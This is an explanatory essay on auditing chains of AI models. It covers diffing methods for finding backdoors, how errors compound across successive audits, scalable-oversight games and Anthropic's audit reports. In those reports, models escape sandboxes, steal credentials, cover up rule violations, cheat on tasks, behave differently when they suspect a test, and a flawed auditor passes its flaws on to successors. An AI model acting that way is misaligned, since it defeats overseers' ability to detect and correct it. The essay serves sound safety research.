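The experimenters averaged δ over all the passages at each of the first five tokens. The passages had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, so most differences between them should average out, leaving whatever the training had added on every passage. To turn the average into words, they inserted it into a prompt and recorded which tokens the model predicted, and they also added it to the model's activations while it wrote. Training only on sequences of numbers had given one model a preference for cats. Inserting that model's average into a prompt produced the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and adding it to the activations put cats into a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

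With the readout and five questions, the agent described 30% of the models in enough detail to score at least four out of five, compared with 1% for the agent with fifty questions and no readout. The agent did about as well on a subset of the models when the experimenters compared the fine-tuned version with its ancestor from before chat training, which covers a longer stretch of training. An overseer might therefore go back to an older, more trusted model if the immediate predecessor is in doubt.

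These results depend heavily on how narrow the training was. Every example in the fine-tuning data shared a theme, and the models seem to have overfitted to it. When the experimenters mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, no agent averaged more than two points out of five. The broad training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant left little or no detectable trace. A real successor gets broad training, so a chain is least likely to meet the conditions in which the method worked best.

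Changes to the weights may be more reliable evidence in some cases. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and compared the altered models with the original. Their best method subtracts the old weights from the new ones, finds the directions in which the change writes most strongly, and translates each direction into a ranked list of words. In 11 of 12 settings, a word that named the backdoor appeared among the first ten. The researchers knew which word to look for, but an auditor would have to notice it in the lists. They also built variants of the backdoors to evade particular methods, and no single method detected all of them.

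For each backdoor, they also trained a harmless control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls. The methods had correctly detected that training had changed something, but not that the change was a backdoor. Successors always differ from their predecessors in thousands of harmless ways, so an overseer in a chain would face this problem at every step.

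*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one way to reduce it. Researchers fit a sparse autoencoder to the original model, then refit it in stages: to the original model on the new data, to the new model on the old data, and finally to the new model on the new data. Only features unique to the last stage are likely to come from the fine-tuning.

The overseer may not always need access to the models' internals for this work. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares only the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next word on ordinary text, to find words that the fine-tuning made more likely. On backdoors with no protection against detection, Petrowitsch and colleagues found that this worked as well as any other method they tried. The method uses more information than a transcript contains, because a word's probability can rise noticeably without the model ever writing that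 word.

All these methods share a blind spot that matters a great deal in a chain. Suppose the predecessor's activations contain a flaw f along with everything else, g, and the successor adds a change c. Then

(g + f + c) − (g + f) = c

and the flaw disappears from the comparison. Petrowitsch and colleagues assume that the original model is harmless, and any overseer that reads only the differences has to assume the same. If the assumption is wrong, each audit in the chain can be accurate about what changed while the flaw passes from model to model.

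### When the successor starts from scratch

Subtraction requires two models with the same architecture and a shared origin. Developers often train a new model from random weights, with a different design. Its activations then have no natural match with the old model's, because even networks that compute the same thing can encode it differently.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) offers the nearest evidence on this case. A crosscoder is a dictionary of features that describes the activations of two models at once. Ordinary crosscoders tend to learn features that both models share, because a shared feature reduces the error in describing both. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model alone. They trained it on 100 million matched pairs of activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which different companies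 built separately.

One feature exclusive to Qwen was for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it made the model write propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and weakening it made the model answer more truthfully where it normally refuses. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. A second comparison found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, that controls its refusal to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers had expected to find political differences but didn't know about the copyright mechanism, so the method can find things nobody was looking for.

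But it is far from an audit. Most of the supposedly exclusive features matched no meaningful difference in behaviour, and the researchers recommend the method only as a first screen. When they trained the same dictionary three times, the Communist Party feature appeared in every run, but the American one appeared in only two. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that an apparent difference between models can come partly from how the dictionary was trained. In a toy model with known answers, one such difference appeared in one set-up but not in another with a larger dictionary and fewer true features. A user could also bring out the behaviours that Jiralerspong and Bricken found by asking the right question, and nobody in the study had hidden an aim in either model.

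A model trained from scratch can be compared with its own earlier checkpoints, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* includes pretraining checkpoints among the models that researchers can compare. A chain of audits could therefore run inside a single training run, starting from random weights, which nobody needs to audit for hidden aims. At each step, the trusted model from the previous generation could examine what changed since the last checkpoint. This avoids having to match two unrelated networks. But the difference between two checkpoints contains a little of everything the model learned in between, and broad changes like these left the faintest traces in the fine-tuning experiments.

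## How errors add up along a chain, and what developers do today

A chain of audits fails if any one audit lets a badly flawed model through, so small error rates at each step can add up to a large one overall. For illustration, suppose each newly trained model is flawed with probability r, and the audit misses a flaw with probability q but never rejects a sound model. If the audit rejects a model, developers train another from scratch and audit it.

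An attempt ends in acceptance if the model is sound, which has probability 1 − r, or if it is flawed and the audit misses the flaw, which has probability rq. The probability that an accepted model is flawed is therefore

f = rq / (1 − r + rq) = rq / (1 − r(1 − q))

If r = 0.2 and the audit misses one flaw in ten, f is about 2.4%, and the chance that ten models in a row are sound is (1 − f)¹⁰, or about 78%. If the audit instead misses half of all flaws, f rises to about 11% and the chance of ten sound models falls to about 31%. Without an audit, that chance would be about 11%.

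For the chain to have a 90% chance of success over ten steps, the audit could miss only about 4% of flaws. In *AuditBench*, the best-equipped investigator missed 42% of planted flaws. At that rate, the chain's chance of success would be 37%. However, naming a planted flaw isn't quite the same task as deciding whether to approve a model.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds:

f / (1 − f) = q × r / (1 − r)

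Passing the audit multiplies the odds that a model is flawed by q, so how far developers can trust a pass depends on how often training produces flawed models. If 99 models in 100 are flawed and the audit misses 1% of flaws, about half of the accepted models are still flawed. Developers would need about 50 attempts to get one acceptance, so a long run of rejections is a reason to distrust the model that finally passes.

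Real audits also raise false alarms. If the audit in the first example rejected 30% of sound models, the ten-step figure would drop from 78% to 70%, because each needless retraining could produce a flawed model that the audit misses.

### Blind spots in common

One remedy is to audit each model twice. If each audit misses 10% of flaws and their mistakes are independent, the ten-step chain's chance of success rises from 78% to about 98%. If the second auditor has the same blind spots as the first, the chance stays at 78%.

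Copies of one model are likely to share many blind spots. Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an alignment research problem and found that, unless it started them in different directions, they all quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Copies used as auditors will probably settle on the same few suspicions in a similar way.

Different models from one developer may share assumptions too. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticises Anthropic's assessment of that model partly because the evaluators came largely from the same model family, so their agreement might reflect what they had in common. *Section 4b*, part of an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic tested one version of this worry by checking whether its models rate a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. Haiku 4.5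 clearly did, while Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview favoured Claude by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. That is reassuring about favouritism, but models from the same family can still miss the same problems even if they don't favour each other.

### When the flawed model does the auditing

In the 78% figure, the whole chain counts as lost once one flawed model passes its audit. Whether that is fair depends on how the flawed model behaves when it audits the next one.

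If a flawed overseer is merely useless and approves everything, the next model still has an 80% chance of being sound, and the chain recovers if it is. In this case, the chance that the tenth model is flawed is only about 3%, barely more than for a single step.

A flawed model that tries to produce flawed successors is much worse. It could reject every sound model until training produced a flawed one, so the chain would never recover, and the tenth model would be flawed 22% of the time. But the saboteur would need five training runs on average before approving a successor, while an honest auditor needs about 1.2, so developers who counted the runs might notice.

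In the amplified chains described earlier, the trusted model also scores its successor throughout training, so a flawed trusted model could pass on its aims without rejecting anything. Even if the flawed model doesn't intend sabotage, a successor that learns to imitate it may pick up the flaw. An auditor that reads only what changed between the two models won't see a flaw they share.

So the danger comes mainly from flaws that each model passes on to the next. One precaution is to keep using earlier auditors, because a flaw that first appeared at step six can't have corrupted the model from step five. But older auditors are also weaker, and they fall further behind with each step.

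### Four games against a stronger opponent

These error rates were invented. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate real ones from games in which one language model tries to get away with something and another tries to stop it. They rated the players on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

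1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and an overseer 400 points behind wins one time in eleven.

Each model has one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. The researchers compared both with the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. They expected that a model below some minimum ability couldn't play a game at all. Above that minimum, its skill would rise in a straight line with general ability until it played so well that more ability made no difference. They checked this on a counting game in which two players take turns adding one to four to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The models' skill levelled off once they had found the perfect strategy.

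The researchers then fitted lines to the results of four games that resemble oversight.

| Game | What the opponent tries to do | Who gains from greater ability | Overseer's success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hide its identity from five villagers and eliminate them | Both, overseers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade a judge, against another debater | Judges only | 51.7% |
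| Backdoor Code | Hide a malicious function in a working program | Both, opponents more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Overseers only | 9.4% |

The result for debate looks much better than the others partly because a judge who flips a coin gets 50%. On one of the other sets of debate questions, more capable judges did hardly any better. The result for code is less alarming than it looks, because more capable opponents were more likely to write a working backdoor but, once they had written one, were no better at fooling the overseer.

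### How many steps to take

The percentages in the table already assume the best number of steps. Engels and colleagues call the arrangement nested scalable oversight. Each trusted model in the chain directly oversees a somewhat stronger one, and every step has to succeed.

Here is a made-up case that uses their formula. The final model is 1,000 points above the first overseer in general ability. Each point of general ability adds one point of skill on both sides, and an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability. With n equal steps, the opponent's lead at each step is 1000/n − 400, and the chance that all n succeed is

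[1 / (1 + 10^((1000/n − 400)/400))]ⁿ

With one step, the opponent is 600 points ahead and the overseer wins 3% of the time. With two steps, the overseer wins both 13% of the time. With five, the overseer is 200 points ahead at each step and wins each one 76% of the time, so it wins all five 25% of the time. With ten, it wins each step 85% of the time, but its chance of winning all ten falls to 19%.

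Smaller steps help only up to a point, because each step has some risk of failure even when the gap is almost zero. In this model, the best step size approaches about 174 points as the overseer's built-in advantage becomes very large. If the overseer has no advantage over an equally able opponent, extra steps do harm, because it would win each one at most half the time. Engels and colleagues found that one large step was best in such games. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best for a middle range of gaps, and in the other three games the best number of steps grew with the gap.

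The researchers calculated these results from single games without playing any nested ones. They assumed that the steps are independent, and they warn that links between steps could make errors compound or shrink. The opponents in these games were also following instructions to deceive, which may differ from having a hidden aim.

Most importantly for internal oversight, the overseers saw only outputs. The villagers followed a conversation, the judges read transcripts, and the code inspectors read a program with its comments removed. The results therefore don't measure what access to internals would add. If it added 200 Elo points, the overseer's odds of success would be multiplied by about 3.2, raising a 10% chance to 26%. The value of internals might also grow or shrink as models become more capable, which would change the best number of steps.

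Engels and colleagues point out that the time between steps matters too. If each step fails with probability p, and there is one step every τ months, the time until the chance of having kept control falls to one half is

τ × log(½) / log(1 − p)

At the 2.4% failure rate from the first example, this is about 28 steps. Those steps would take 28 years at one a year, but less than two and a half years at one a month. Anthropic issued system cards, the reports that accompany a new model, for at least eight models between April and November 2026. Some of those releases were small upgrades, so they may not all count as steps.

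### Who reads whose internals

Anthropic's 2026 reports describe several audits of the internals of models it was about to release. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs, which trace how features inside a model contribute to its answer. It also used natural language autoencoders, the readers made from copies of the model being studied. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and these readers helped Anthropic find the training data that caused it. They also revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

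Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes it as the company's most capable model to date. In its audit, an earlier version of Mythos Preview read the model's activations, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, another part of the online summary. Because this reader might confabulate, the auditors gave weight to a concept only when it appeared consistently at several positions in the text. They also pushed the model along directions in its activations that represent emotions. Pushing towards positive emotions made destructive actions more common and pushing towards negative ones made them less common, so these representations had some influence on the model's behaviour.

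Early versions of Mythos Preview escaped from sandboxes (closed test environments), stole credentials and covered up rule violations. *Overview*, from the same summary, reports that features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active during this behaviour. In another case, the model cheated on a training task, and Anthropic found from the model's activations that it was thinking about how to avoid detection.

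| Model | Who or what read its internals | Reader's strength | What the audit found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Copies of the model, plus oracles, features and attribution graphs | Equal, for the copies | Cause of replies in the wrong language; unspoken awareness of tests |
| Mythos Preview | An earlier version of the model, plus features and emotion directions | About equal | Signs of concealment during cover-ups; thoughts about avoiding detection |
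| Mythos 5 | Not named with the finding | Not stated | Awareness that some reckless actions were transgressive |

The last row comes from the summary of the June card for Mythos 5, where Anthropic reports the result of its "interpretability analyses" without naming a reader or a tool.

In the audits where the reader is known, it was about as strong as the subject. This is partly unavoidable, because a developer usually has no model stronger than its newest flagship. So these audits aren't examples of the easy case, and they have the strengths and weaknesses of any overseer that is a copy of its subject.

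Developers do have a stronger overseer when they release a smaller model after a larger one. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to review its alignment report on Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after the Mythos Preview card. Mythos Preview commented that the evaluation had been done under time pressure and that some questions remained unanswered. Such comments are useful, but Mythos Preview was reviewing a written report, so its review depended on what the investigators chose to include.

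### A review that missed the worst

Before allowing its staff to use Mythos Preview as an agent, Anthropic gave a team 24 hours to look for signs of misalignment. *Section 4a* of the online summary describes about a dozen parallel lines of investigation, involving specialists in alignment, interpretability and security. The team found no coherent misaligned goals, but it missed the most concerning behaviours, which Anthropic found only later, by monitoring the model's use inside the company.

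This is one real miss from one rushed audit, so it is weak evidence about the usual rate. But it fits a pattern in these reports. In the clearest cases, people already knew about the odd behaviour and used internals to explain it. In the Haiku game, too, internals helped an investigator find the motive behind habits that were already visible. An overseer deciding whether to approve a successor needs to find problems that haven't shown up yet, and there is much less evidence that internals help with that.

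Anthropic's estimate of how well it can catch problems also has gaps. Anthropic had people attack the system that monitors training to see whether bad behaviour could get past it. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic corrected it to clarify that they had attacked only one key component of the system.

### Models that suspect a test

An audit can miss a flaw because the model recognises that it is being audited. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that natural language autoencoders detected a belief that the task was an evaluation on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, every behavioural test can miss the same flaw, and adding more of them won't help.

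With access to a model's internals, investigators can suppress its representation of being tested and see how its behaviour changes, which they can't do by reading outputs alone. When Anthropic did this with Opus 4.7, deceptive behaviour increased more than it had in any earlier generation. Anthropic called the result moderately concerning and released the model.

In November 2026, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which could only be solved by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the tasks, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But the outputs of Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted twin, Fable 5.2, also mentioned suspicion of a test more often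 than those of any other recent Claude model, so some of the drop might come from recognising the test. Anthropic says this suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

Outside testers reduce the risk of shared assumptions. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and the evaluation group METR tested the model before release. Anthropic also drew on interpretability research, though Help Net Security doesn't say which model or tool examined the model's internals.

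### A verdict carried from card to card

A developer's reasoning can form a chain even when no model formally audits its successor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects everything they do. The argument relies partly on experience with earlier Claude models, and also on experiments with deliberately bad training, details of how the company trained these models, and its audits. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

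Each new card can then refer back to the last verdict. *Claude Opus 4.8* quotes Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8, which described the risk from misalignment as "unchanged" since Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, meaning very low but higher than for earlier models. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic described only what had changed. The commentator thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the company considered two supporting claims weaker than before, including the claim that its audits make hidden misalignment unlikely. It kept its conclusion because it thought there was more than enough other evidence.

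Thezvi likes the format but worries that it will keep old arguments in use too long, with each small change dismissed in turn. The worry is reasonable, because if every release raised the risk by 10%, eight releases would more than double it, yet no single card would show a dramatic change.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised its risk estimate from very low to low. The reason was greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not an audit of internals. METR later questioned the Risk Report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

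### The case for bootstrapping

Several plans for very capable AI rely on bootstrapping, which means using each generation of trusted models to check or align the next, and eventually to do most of the alignment research. Sam Bowman, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, defends the beginning of such a process in *Putting up Bumpers*. He doesn't expect researchers to understand alignment well enough, in the time available, to get it right on the first try, but he thinks they can detect failures and try again.

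In Bowman's plan, developers audit a model at several points in training with many largely independent methods, including interpretability and unusual prompts. If one method finds a warning sign, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier point in training and continue differently. They keep monitoring after release. Bowman argues that a model of roughly human-expert ability would struggle to evade half a dozen good methods at once. It would have to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning, hide them from anyone reading its activations, and tell real opportunities from tests.

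In the error calculation, the benefit of adding methods depends on whether they miss flaws independently. If six methods each miss half of all flaws independently, together they miss 1.6%, and a ten-step chain has a 96% chance of staying sound. But if one in ten flawed models evades every method for a common reason, such as recognising when it is being tested, that chance can't exceed 78%, however many methods developers add.

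Bowman also acknowledges a weakness in the plan, which is that every round of detection and retraining selects slightly for models that pass the tests, whether or not they are safe. He thinks an excellent, varied set of methods might withstand thousands of rounds, while two or three methods might fail after a handful.

He also limits the claim to early systems that aren't far beyond human experts. More capable models may be harder to align and may get around the tests in ways no human would have thought of. He hopes that by then the early systems, once trusted, will be doing much of the safety research. *Putting up Bumpers* is therefore mainly an argument that people can get a trustworthy first overseer, which every chain needs.

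Redwood Research's conditions for handing over the work to AIs are that the AIs aren't scheming and are sufficiently aligned. One defender of the idea imagines a series of AI researchers, each able to work alone for twice as long as the one before. The version that can work for N months controls the 2N-month version while it does short tasks, then trusts it to create a version that can work for 4N months. The people at the start couldn't control the final version, but the defender claims they could still trust it, because trust passes along the chain even though control doesn't.

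### The case against

Critics reply that this is the weakest part of the argument. One compared the chain to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on. The defender accepted the comparison but said "creating" would be a better word than "controlling". The critic's deeper objection was that the plan fails at its first step if it is hard to get trustworthy work from a machine as able as a top researcher.

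Even if the first step works, many more must follow. Going from one month of independent work to a thousand years takes about 14 doublings. At the 2.4% failure rate from the first example, all 14 would succeed about 71% of the time, and at the 11% rate, about 19% of the time.

Another critic objects to relying on bootstrapping at all. He argues that developers who expect alignment to be too hard for people to solve don't know how hard it is, and plan to solve it with an untried method. He compares this to planning a moon landing with wooden rockets and hoping somebody will invent metalworking on the way. He questions how much confidence the plan deserves but doesn't identify a particular step that must fail. His strongest point is that developers rarely describe the plan as a risky last resort, which makes it harder for everyone to agree to slow down.

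The same critic doubts that companies would carry out the plan. Companies assign only a small share of their many capable employees to alignment, and they may divide their AI workers the same way. One reply is that a constant share might be enough. If a company always spends 5% of its resources on alignment, the amount of alignment work grows as its models become more capable. Whether it grows fast enough depends on how quickly the problem gets harder.

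Anthropic's experiment with nine copies of Opus 4.6 provides some evidence for both sides. The copies looked for better ways for a weak model to train a stronger one. Two human researchers had recovered 23% of the gap between what the weak teacher could achieve and the best the strong model could do. The copies recovered 97% after five days, for about \$18,000. Their best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming. When Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its own production system, it made no significant difference.

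Some copies also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, without using the teacher. Anthropic caught these attempts, but the task had a single clear score, and most alignment problems don't. Anthropic concludes that the bottleneck may move from having ideas to checking them.

### Better or worse with each step

Much of this dispute depends on whether error rates fall or rise as models get stronger. A critic of Google DeepMind's version of the plan argued that a new model would be at most as well aligned as the one that judged it, and probably less. A defender replied that the new model could be better or worse aligned than its judge. A stronger model may be better at finding situations where a model would misbehave, so its successor can train on a wider range of them.

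In the first example, the audit misses one flawed model in ten, and one new model in five is flawed at the start. If that share halves at every step, as the defender might hope, all ten steps stay sound about 96% of the time, and most of the risk is in the first two. If the share instead rises by five percentage points at every step, all ten stay sound about 44% of the time, and most of the risk is in the last few, where people are least able to check.
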